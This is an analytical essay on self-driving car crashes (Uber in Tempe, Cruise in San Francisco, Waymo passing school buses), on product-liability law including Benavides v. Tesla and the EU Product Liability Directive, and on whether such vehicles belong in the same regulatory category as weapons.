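The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is its report on Elaine Herzberg's death. Investigators found no fault in the Volvo's brakes, lights, suspension or tires, and the driving system had reported no sensor failure. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and traveling at 44 mph.

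The software first classed the pedestrian as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" before settling mostly on "bicycle". At each switch it disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks, although the company's test drivers routinely encountered them and Uber trained the drivers for this on a closed course with motorized dummies.

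The software recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second, because engineers worried about false alarms, and then to brake hard only if that would avoid the collision altogether. Short accounts of the crash suggest, wrongly, that Uber had simply switched off emergency braking. After the one-second delay, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the car sounded an alert, began to slow gently and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking at the software's limit of 7 meters per second squared as soon as it recognized the emergency would have cut the impact speed to roughly 18 mph. But Uber had also capped how quickly braking could build up, and that cap would have eliminated most of the reduction.

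Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which Uber turned off whenever its software was driving. The two companies' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but when a British laboratory reconstructed the crash with a dummy, the car also either stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

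The remaining safeguard was the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose phone was streaming a television show. Vasquez looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. As Chesterman observes, the car was in theory a Level 2 vehicle, but its driver behaved as though it were Level 3.

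The investigators also faulted Uber for expecting too much of one person. People are bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and they watch it less closely as it improves. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car. It had cameras pointed at its drivers but seldom reviewed the footage, and it had no safety division or formal safety plan.

The Tempe collision was a failure of the system rather than the equipment. Uber had a reason for each of its decisions, but each one removed a safeguard or increased reliance on the one that remained. If safeguards fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances. By Volvo's figures, its braking system would have failed to prevent the collision in 3 cases out of 20, so turning it off made a collision of this kind nearly seven times as likely. The backup driver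 was not an independent safeguard, because software that usually drove well made it harder for the driver to pay attention. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver and an empty Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a green light side by side. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 mph and fled. The impact threw her in front of the robotaxi, which hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again toward the curb and dragged her about 20 feet.

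Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the crash. It filed Quinn Emanuel's findings with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two accounts into one timeline. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who helped write UL 4600, warns that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that both accounts probably favor Cruise. Smith (2024), a law professor, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors, Cruise's owner, and that the firm left General Motors' internal discussions out of its findings.

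The robotaxi moved because its software had wrongly registered a side collision, and Cruise had programmed it to pull out of traffic after one. One of its cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout. The robotaxi stopped only because a wheel was slipping against her body. Otherwise, it could have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Koopman describes the problem as "functional insufficiencies", which ISO 21448 addresses. But in November, before Exponent finished its analysis, Cruise had told regulators that the software had a safety defect and recalled it in all 950 of its driverless cars. Cruise said that a car with the corrected software would have stayed where it was (NHTSA, 2025). Exponent's finding and Cruise's defect report are consistent only if "failure" means that a program did something its designers had not intended. The robotaxi did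 what they had intended it to do after a side impact, but their design did too little to guard against misjudging the impact.

It is harder to say whether the robotaxi should have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman replies that almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software had predicted paths for the two that could meet, but it did not account for a collision between other road users. The robotaxi had also sped up by about 8 mph while she crossed its lane, because the software calculated that she would be gone before it arrived. Even so, few human drivers could have stopped once she landed in front of them. The dragging is much less excusable, since Exponent itself accepted that an attentive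 driver would have noticed an impact and stopped to investigate.

Cruise's staff also handled the crash badly. Remote workers in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, while it was dragging the woman, and one saw that she had been flung onto the hood. There is no sign that any of them called emergency services, but a bystander did. Cruise treated the crash as minor for two hours. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but those who briefed federal and state regulators did not mention it and relied on a video that poor internet connections may have cut short. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

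The crash began as an ordinary case of dangerous equipment, a working car with a bad driver, and became a system failure when the robotaxi and Cruise's staff responded to it. By contrast, a Waymo car that hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, stopped almost at once. The NTSB found that a remote worker called 911 before directing the car to the curb.

The Uber and Cruise crashes seem to support opposite conclusions about whether a human should be on board. Koopman thinks a safety driver in the Cruise car could have prevented the dragging, which is surely right, and might have slowed down before the first impact. But the Uber car had a safety driver and still killed someone. Pete Harckham's bill to require a licensed driver in every heavy autonomous vehicle would therefore protect people less than it seems to, unless companies also checked that drivers were watching and gave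 them enough to do to stay alert.

### Waymo and the school buses

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. As a side effect, a car waiting behind a stopped school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 3,067 affected cars, every driverless car running that software. One update gave all of them the same fault, whereas three thousand human drivers would not all start making the same mistake in the same month.

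Waymo's engineers traced the fault in October and sent a correction to the whole fleet between November 5 and 17. Police had issued 12 citations by then, and nobody had been hurt.

One update does not seem to have solved the problem, though. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) described two more cases in Austin that January. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents had come after it. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Later changes may have worked, but citations include only the cases that someone reported and the police pursued.

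Problems other than the one with school buses also affected the whole fleet. A May 2026 recall covered 3,791 Waymo vehicles whose software might drive into standing water (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes a June recall of 3,871 vehicles that might enter closed-off roadworks.

A correction reaches every car in one company's fleet but not its rivals' cars. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology criticizes this "privatization of learning", in which each developer keeps what it learns from its own data. Airlines, by contrast, learn from one another's crashes because the NTSB publishes its findings. A rival developer can read about Herzberg's death, but not about most of the near misses Uber recorded on the same streets.

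### Four hard cases

**Worn brakes** are an equipment failure that affects only one car. A human driver may notice that the car is slow to stop, but a robotaxi won't detect this unless its designers provided for it. Suppose the software calculates stopping distances for braking at 7 meters per second squared and the worn brakes manage only 5. From 50 km/h the car needs about 19 meters to stop instead of 14, and it is still doing about 27 km/h where the software predicted it would stop. A company can have the software compare the braking it requests with the braking it gets, and send the car for repair when they differ. If the company did not do this, both the equipment and the system failed.

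**An outdated map** can mislead a car's software even when no part is broken. Cruise's map had an error, and the software wrongly registered that the robotaxi had not yet reached the outermost lane, according to CarExpert's *GM's driverless car division admits failings after pedestrian collision*. That helped set off the move toward the curb. Every car using the map on that street would have had the same false information, but cars elsewhere would not. Koopman thinks map errors are inevitable, so the software has to cope with them. This seems right, because streets change overnight, and a driver with an old paper map would still be expected to look at the road.

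A remote worker's wrong answer caused one of the Austin incidents in January 2026. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car had stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out. The worker was not driving, and Waymo decided when the car should request help, what the worker could see and whether a "no" could override what the car's own cameras showed, so the incident should not be treated as a careless operator's misuse of sound equipment. Waymo's staff helped its cars more than 160,000 times in California in one quarter of 2026, so even one wrong answer in 10,000 would mean about 16 errors in three months. Waymo should expect such errors and design the car so that a single one is not enough to send it past a school bus.

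Once people buy driverless cars, owners may be able to skip safety updates, which was not possible in Waymo's recall because Waymo owned every car. Skipping a safety update resembles neglecting worn brakes, and British insurers can already refuse to pay a policyholder who is hurt after knowingly skipping one. The comparison is imperfect because an owner can have a mechanic inspect brakes but cannot judge what an update does. Updates can also make a car worse. By Waymo's account, its cars began passing school buses only with the August 2025 release, so a car without that release would have been safer in that respect. The manufacturer is usually better placed to decide, and it can stop a car from driving itself until the owner installs an important correction. If it leaves the choice to the owner, it shares responsibility for the result.

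### How bad and how often

A vehicle's mass and speed determine how bad a failure can be, while the system driving it determines how often failures happen. Uber's Volvos weighed the same after Herzberg's death, but their software changed. When Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from six months later, the car recognized her at about 290 feet, started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, and stopped before hitting her. Uber ran this test itself, but the software changes are the kind that would be expected to help, such as keeping an object's tracking history when the software reclassifies it.

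The division is not exact. A truck's weight can make collisions more frequent, because it takes longer to stop. The system also affects severity, since it chooses the speed and decides what to do after an impact. The robotaxi reached a top speed of 7.7 mph while dragging the woman. At that speed, a 2,000 kg car has about a fifteenth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph. Mass and speed limited how much harm the car could do, but within that limit the system made her injuries much worse by moving the car again.

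Risk depends on both how often a vehicle fails and how much harm each failure does, so a heavier vehicle needs a more reliable system to be equally safe. If a software error would kill three times as many people each time it happened in a loaded truck as in a taxi, the truck has to make that error a third as often. This is a good reason to ask more of companies such as Aurora and Kodiak before their trucks run without drivers. Harckham's threshold of 10,000 pounds identifies the vehicles whose failures would do the most damage. To estimate how often they would fail, an inspector would have to study the test results, the backups, the staffing of the remote centers and how quickly the company had corrected earlier faults.

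## Product defect: when a self-driving system is legally defective

An inspector who studied a company's tests, backups and staffing before its trucks went on the road would look for many of the same weaknesses as a victim's lawyer would after a crash. But in a product-liability case the lawyer has to show that a defect in the vehicle caused the injury, and a machine can be very dangerous without having a defect.

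### From mislabeled poison to a wooden wheel

In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), New York's highest court considered a jar of belladonna, a poison, that a drug dealer named Winchester had labeled as dandelion extract. The jar passed through two druggists before Mary Ann Thomas took some of its contents and nearly died. Sellers then generally owed a duty of care only to people they had a contract with, and Thomas had bought nothing from Winchester. The court ruled for her anyway, because mislabeling a poison puts life in immediate danger. It added that someone hurt by a badly built wagon could not sue the builder without a contract.

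For the next 60 years, victims without a contract often had to persuade judges that the thing that hurt them was "inherently dangerous", as poisons and explosives were. *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916) changed that. Donald MacPherson was injured when a wooden wheel on his car collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it properly. MacPherson had bought the car from a dealer, so he had no contract with Buick. Buick argued that a car was not inherently dangerous. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the duty covered anything "reasonably certain to place life and limb in peril when negligently made". This included a car designed to go 50 mph, which needed sound wheels. The chief judge dissented, noting that MacPherson had been going only 8 mph.

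Cardozo also wrote that the rule was not limited to things "which in their normal operation are implements of destruction". The court could therefore hold Buick liable without treating its car as something like a gun. The question became what would happen if the maker was careless, rather than what kind of article had hurt the victim. MacPherson still had to show carelessness, a requirement that American courts mostly dropped for manufacturing flaws in the 1960s.

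A product can be dangerous without being defective. A kitchen knife has to be sharp to be useful, and everyone knows it is sharp, but it is defective if the blade snaps because of bad steel. A rifle's power to kill is not a defect, but firing when dropped probably is. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in a suit against Tesla, applies the same principle, that a manufacturer does not have to design a product "totally incapable of injuring" people. A 40-ton truck is therefore not defective merely because of its weight, and premise 1 of the weapons argument, that a large vehicle at speed can kill, does not help a victim prove a defect.

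### Three kinds of defect

American law recognizes defects in manufacture, design and warnings. The bakery van's cracked brake hose is a manufacturing defect, because the van wasn't built as its maker intended. If every van left the factory with a hose too thin for its brakes, the defect would be in the design. If the hose was sound but wore out after five years and the maker didn't warn owners to replace it, the defect would be the missing warning.

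The distinction matters because a victim of a manufacturing defect does not have to show that anyone should have done better. The distinction is less clear for software. If a robotaxi runs a red light, its developers did not intend it to, so a victim could argue that the car departed from its intended design. In the Tesla suit, the plaintiffs asked the judge to leave open whether mistakes in developing artificial intelligence could count as manufacturing defects. She refused, because a manufacturing defect is an error in making a particular product, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that their car differed from the others. On that view, the fault that sent Waymo's cars past school buses was a design defect, if it was a defect at all, since more than 3,000 cars had it.

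That seems right as a reading of Florida law, but it makes the case harder for a victim of bad software than for a victim of a bad hose. In *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, Marchant and Lindor (2012) expected design defects to be the main ground for suits over autonomous vehicles. They thought manufacturing defects would be rare and makers could meet the duty to warn fairly easily.

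### Two tests for a design

Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in another way the maker could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

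The consumer-expectation test works best for simple failures. Anybody would expect a robotaxi to stop at a red light, but few people know how quickly software should detect a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. Axelrad (2026) describes a case in which a two-year-old climbed into a parked Tesla that his mother had left open with the key fob inside, and drove it into her. A California appeals court decided in March 2026 that the test did not apply, because the mother had not shown that the design fell below the "commonly accepted, minimal safety assumptions" of ordinary consumers. Marchant and Lindor reported that many states were moving away from the test, especially for technical questions. Florida still uses it alongside the risk-utility test.

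An invented example shows how the risk-utility test works. A company plans to build 100,000 driverless cars and could add a $500 sensor to each, for a total of $50 million. Suppose the sensors would prevent 10 deaths over the life of the cars. American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, so the benefit is $130 million, and a car without the sensor is probably defective. If the sensors would prevent only 2 deaths, the benefit is $26 million and leaving them out is reasonable. The break-even point is just under 4 deaths. The hazard from the cars' mass and speed is the same in both cases, but the car without the sensor is probably defective only in the first.

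Real designs have more than one effect. The sensor might also make cars brake for shadows and get hit from behind. If it prevented 10 deaths but caused 7, it would save a net 3 lives, worth $39 million, and the company could again leave it out. The calculation should also include injuries, which are much more common than deaths.

Marchant and Lindor doubt that juries will do the calculation this way. In the version with 2 deaths, each family's lawyer can point to one dead person and one $500 part. Once an accident has shown what to look for, an expert can nearly always describe a small change that would have prevented it. If each family won $30 million, the company would pay $60 million for omitting a sensor that would have cost $50 million in total. That would give it a reason to install the sensor, even though the money could save more lives elsewhere.

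### A careful driver, the best system or the fleet's record

Both tests need something to compare the vehicle with, and legal scholars disagree about what that should be.

The most familiar standard for judging a self-driving system is a careful human driver. The lawyer Jeffrey Gurney argued in 2017 that courts should treat the manufacturer as the driver and ask whether a reasonable person would have avoided the crash. Similarly, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) think in *Mind the Gaps* that people can reasonably expect software that replaces a driver to be at least as safe as a person taking due care, and that it is fair to hold everyone on the road to one code of conduct. Jurors can apply this standard without judging code because they know what careful driving looks like. But the standard doesn't account for what software can do better than people, such as watching in every direction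 at once.

Comparing the car with the best system available would deal with that problem, and the risk-utility test already leans toward this comparison because a victim's expert can present a rival's software as the alternative design. But applied strictly, it would make every fleet except the safest one defective. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, cites a Florida statute under which a design is judged by the state of the art when the product was manufactured. That limit suits a car that stays as the factory built it, but it is unclear how to apply it to a 2025 robotaxi that received new software last week.

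In a 2017 article, the law professor Mark Geistfeld proposed judging self-driving systems largely by the fleet's overall record. A maker could satisfy its duty to design safe driving software by showing, through testing before sale, that its vehicles are at least twice as safe as human-driven ones. It would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk. A maker that did both would not owe damages merely because a properly working system crashed, but it would still be liable for faulty hardware and programming errors, and often for hacking.

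The table applies the three standards to three crashes, each involving a car from a fleet that is twice as safe as human drivers overall. The second crash is the earlier case of a pedestrian who steps out 25 meters ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, where a human driver would hit the pedestrian at about 42 km/h. This time the car's software reacts in one second and the car hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h, while a car with a rival's faster software would have stopped in time.

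| Crash | Careful human driver | Best available system | Fleet's overall record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recognizes a woman at dusk a second late, and an attentive person would have stopped | Defective | Defective, if a better system would have stopped | Not defective, unless a programming error caused the delay |
| Pedestrian steps out 25 meters ahead | Not defective | Defective, if the rival's software was a practical option | Not defective |
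| Car passes a stopped school bus after a bad update and hits a child | Defective | Defective | Defective, if the update counts as a programming error |

The last column depends on telling a programming error from the ordinary limits of a working system, which will be difficult. A court could call Waymo's school-bus fault an error because the cars broke a clear traffic rule, but there is no such rule for how soon a camera should recognize someone at dusk.

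Existing law gives the fleet's record less weight than Geistfeld would. According to Marchant and Lindor, General Motors defended a pickup in the 1990s by arguing that it was as safe overall as most vehicles, although its side-mounted fuel tanks could burn after a side impact. Juries were largely unpersuaded, and one awarded $101 million in punitive damages, though an appeals court later ordered a new trial. Vaccines save far more people than they harm, yet their makers faced so many suits that Congress limited their liability in 1986.

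A bus driver with 30 spotless years who runs a red light still has to pay for the crash, and it is hard to see why a company should be treated better because its other cars stopped. Geistfeld's supporters could reply that a careful person can always stop at a red light, while no engineer can remove every error from a large program. That may be true of some errors, but a court has to decide whether it is true of the one that caused the crash. A good record seems more useful as a defense against punitive damages, since a company that has cut injuries by 80% is unlikely to have been indifferent to safety.

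*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes another option, from the law professor Mihailis Diamantis. An automated system would count as reasonable if it caused less harm than the weighted average for everyone doing the same task, human and automated. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and its cars have 0.67. If such cars drove 1% of all miles, the average would be about 3.74, and if they drove half, it would be 2.22. A company whose cars had 3 injury crashes per million miles would therefore pass at first and fail later, even if its cars got no worse. The standard would become stricter automatically as the technology spread, but it would start out lenient because the human average includes drunk drivers.

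### Benavides v. Tesla

The largest verdict so far over driving software came from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, switched on. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

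McGee drove badly. He told police that he had looked down and run the stop sign, and he later agreed that he could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at 62 mph. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. Autopilot had shut off for inattention 23 times in the three months he owned the car. He could clear each of these "strikeouts" by shifting into park and back into drive.

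The plaintiffs argued that the design encouraged this sort of driving. Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. According to the Chamber of Commerce brief, the plaintiffs said the car should have had three further features:

- software that blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for
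- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

They also attacked the warnings. Tesla replied that everyone knows not to drive without looking. Judge Beth Bloom thought the relevant question was whether everyone knew not to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. McGee had thought of it as a copilot, and in Tesla's own surveys many consumers thought the name meant the car could drive itself. The car's screen displayed instructions to keep hands on the wheel, but no warning about the risk of death or injury. The manual included that warning, but McGee never read it, and an expert said its electronic format made the warnings hard to find. The judge left these questions to a jury.

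In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's at $70 million, judging by his award. Tesla's 33% share of the combined $129 million was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had already settled. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

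Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court in Atlanta. On July 9 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking it to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply Florida's limit. The effect of that limit depends partly on whether the court multiplies Tesla's share of the compensatory damages or the full $129 million. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would reduce the total award to about $170 million. Three times the full amount is $387 million, which would leave the award unchanged. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending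 in August.

In its brief, the Chamber also disputes the finding of a defect, arguing that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented such reckless driving, that the three features were not standard, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms. The point about false alarms is serious because the risk-utility test is meant to weigh such trade-offs. The point about industry practice is weaker for the other two features, because General Motors' Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver.

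Tesla's best argument is probably about causation. The plaintiffs' experts admitted that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had made him complacent, so he would probably have been paying more attention without it. His 23 strikeouts can support either side, because they show that he ignored warnings and that Tesla had recorded his misuse and did little to restrict it. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the underlying question, how far a company must go to make a product foolproof, as an old one.

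Tesla has since settled other suits, including one in June 2026 over a pedestrian's death involving its Full Self-Driving system and one in September 2026 over a Model S that hit a fire truck on a California highway in 2023, killing the driver, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Settlements compensate victims but do not produce rulings that other courts can follow.

### How far Benavides predicts driverless cases

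Much of the case against Tesla in *Benavides* was about how drivers respond to a system they must supervise. A robotaxi has no driver to become complacent, misunderstand the product's name or ignore an alarm. Someone hit by a Cybercab would have to argue that the software drove badly, a question the *Benavides* jury could largely avoid.

McGee's 67% share of the blame reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million. If a driverless car caused the same losses and nobody else was at fault, the companies behind it would owe the full $129 million. Sartor and colleagues conclude that liability at Levels 4 and 5 falls mostly on manufacturers and programmers, since passengers do not drive.

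Warnings would matter less, because a company can warn the buyer of a driverless car not to skip updates, but that warning won't reach pedestrians. The argument about unsuitable roads still applies almost unchanged. A company that sends a car into heavy snow that its sensors cannot handle has made much the same mistake as one that lets drivers use a system designed for highways on a country road.

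Another difference is that robotaxi companies sell rides, not cars. Product-liability law developed around the sale of goods, and Marchant and Lindor cite the view that programming is a service, so a victim would have to prove that the programmer was negligent. An American court might still treat the car and its software as a product, particularly if the same company made both. This issue did not arise for McGee, who had bought his Tesla.

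### Proving a defect in opaque software

Mary Cummings, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs in *Benavides*, could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brake or the brake had failed on its own. The plaintiffs explained that the systems depended on each other and that complex algorithms made the relationship between them "opaque". Judge Bloom let the case go forward because there was enough other evidence that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash.

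Dickinson thinks courts can handle such problems without new statutes. Negligence and product liability already cover most crashes, and for the harder ones courts can choose among several established methods. One is *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court presume carelessness when an accident is the kind that ordinarily happens only if someone was careless. In the classic case, from England in 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a window onto a passerby. In 2013 a federal judge let a sudden-acceleration suit against Toyota proceed even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify a specific software bug. Dickinson adds that courts could extend strict liability to AI systems, or leave the law as it is and let victims rely on their own insurance.

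He objects to new statutes because legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, large companies shape the rules, and outdated rules are hard to repeal. One of his examples is a 1901 Minnesota law requiring elevator operators in larger cities to hold licenses. The law resembles Pete Harckham's bill to require a licensed driver in every heavy autonomous truck.

The Minnesota example is a good warning against fixing one safety measure in law. But the methods on Dickinson's list lead to different results. The woman hit at dusk by a robotaxi that recognized her a second late would recover under strict liability, but would probably get nothing under current law. *Res ipsa loquitur* might help a cyclist hit by a car that ran a red light, but it would help her less, since even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians at dusk. Until appeals courts choose among these methods, neither victims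 nor companies can know which rule applies.

Cost is the other difficulty. Gurney argued in 2013 that proving a software defect could cost more than a minor claim was worth. *Benavides* shows that a claim can reach a jury under existing law, but the crash had killed one person and badly injured another, so the likely award could pay for years of expert work. The verdict came more than six years after the crash.

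Evidence can be hard to get even in a large case. Tesla told the plaintiffs in *Benavides* that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher retrieved it. Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, reported that Judge Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for what she found to be deliberate misconduct. A rule requiring companies to keep crash logs and hand them over would have helped these plaintiffs more than any change to the definition of a defect.

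Engineers might also make software's decisions easier to examine. Sartor and colleagues wrote part of the British Highway Code, the official rules for road users, in a form that people can read and a computer can apply. In their simulation, cars at junctions check the rules before moving, and the system can show the steps behind each answer, which would help explain why a car pulled out at a stop sign. But the simulation assumes that the sensors are correct, and in the Uber crash the trouble began when the software could not identify what its sensors had detected.

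### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, addresses several of these problems. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, whether the software comes installed in a car or arrives later as an update. This avoids the uncertainty in American law about whether programming is a service. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

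The victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, a product's ability to keep learning after sale. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, which rules out the strictest version of the best-available-system standard. The directive also addresses the timing problem that Florida's statute leaves open. If the manufacturer keeps control of a car through updates, it can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to provide an update needed for safety.

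The biggest change is in how victims prove their claims. Someone who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

- the company does not disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use

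If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

A robotaxi running a red light would probably count as an obvious malfunction. The woman hit at dusk would have a harder case, but a better one than in the United States. She could obtain the car's logs, and if experts still could not explain the delay, she could ask the court to presume a defect because one was likely. The company could answer by showing that no reasonable system would have recognized her sooner. Most car crash victims in Germany and France will not need to do this, because they can already collect from the vehicle's insurer without proving a defect. The directive will matter more to the insurer, which can take over the victim's claim and pursue the manufacturer.

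Member states have until December 9 to write the directive into national law. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's 1989 product liability act. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Cars put on the market before the deadline generally remain under the old rules, so for years, two robotaxis of the same model could be subject to different rules of proof.

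## Regulatory category: weapons control compared with vehicle approval

The weapons argument is that self-driving vehicles belong in the same regulatory category as weapons. A product's regulatory category determines which agency oversees it, what that agency can require and when it can intervene. One way to judge the argument is to apply existing weapons rules to a robotaxi and see what would change.

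### American gun rules applied to a robotaxi

Federal gun law mostly controls people. Under the Gun Control Act, anyone in the business of making or selling guns needs a license from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. The bureau checks, among other things, that the applicant is at least 21, may legally have guns and has business premises. If Waymo needed such a license, officials would check its managers and buildings but would have no reason to examine its software.

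Licensed dealers must also run an FBI background check on each buyer, which blocks sales to people with felony convictions and several other groups. Federal law does not require a check for sales between private owners in the same state. A check on people buying a Tesla Cybercab might keep some of the cars away from criminals, but it would not make the cars drive better. It also would not apply to robotaxi passengers, who buy only a ride.

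Cars are already subject to stricter registration rules than most guns. States register every car that uses public roads, while a 1986 statute forbids the federal government to set up a general gun registry. The exceptions are machine guns, silencers, short-barreled rifles and a few other classes, which owners have had to register since 1934. Civilians cannot own machine guns made after May 1986. Applying that rule to driverless cars would ban private ownership, but a legislature could pass such a ban without classifying the cars as machine guns.

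The biggest difference is in how design is regulated. No federal agency sets general safety standards for guns made in the United States. When Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972, it kept both cars and guns out of the commission's reach, but cars already had their own safety regulator. Federal law does require guns to be detectable by metal detectors and dealers to supply a lock or similar device with each handgun. Imported handguns have to score enough points for size and safety features, but a domestic maker can sell the same design without passing that test. A few states, including California and Massachusetts, require handguns to pass drop tests.

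No federal agency can order a gun recall. In 2015 the gunmaker Taurus settled a class action over nearly a million pistols that the plaintiffs said could fire when dropped. Private lawyers brought the case because no regulator could bring one. If gun law had covered Waymo's cars when they began driving past stopped school buses, no federal agency could have made the company fix them.

Classifying self-driving cars as weapons might also give their owners constitutional protection. The Second Amendment protects a right to keep and bear arms, and since 2022 the Supreme Court has required gun laws to fit the country's historical tradition of regulation. Courts would probably not treat a taxi as an "arm", whatever a statute called it. But anyone who wants stricter control because they believe a car is a weapon would have to explain why its owner would not get the same protection as a gun owner.

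### The 2005 Act and Smith & Wesson v. Mexico

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 stops most suits against gun makers and sellers over harm from criminal misuse of their guns. Its six exceptions allow:

- suits against someone convicted of knowingly transferring a gun for use in a crime
- suits against sellers for negligent entrustment, or for negligence that consists of breaking a safety statute
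- suits over a knowing violation of a statute on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation helped cause the harm
- suits for breach of contract or warranty
- suits over a defect in design or manufacture, when someone was using the gun as intended or in a foreseeable way
- enforcement actions by the US attorney general

Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the exception for marketing, arguing that Remington had advertised its rifle in a way that broke Connecticut's unfair-trade law. Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

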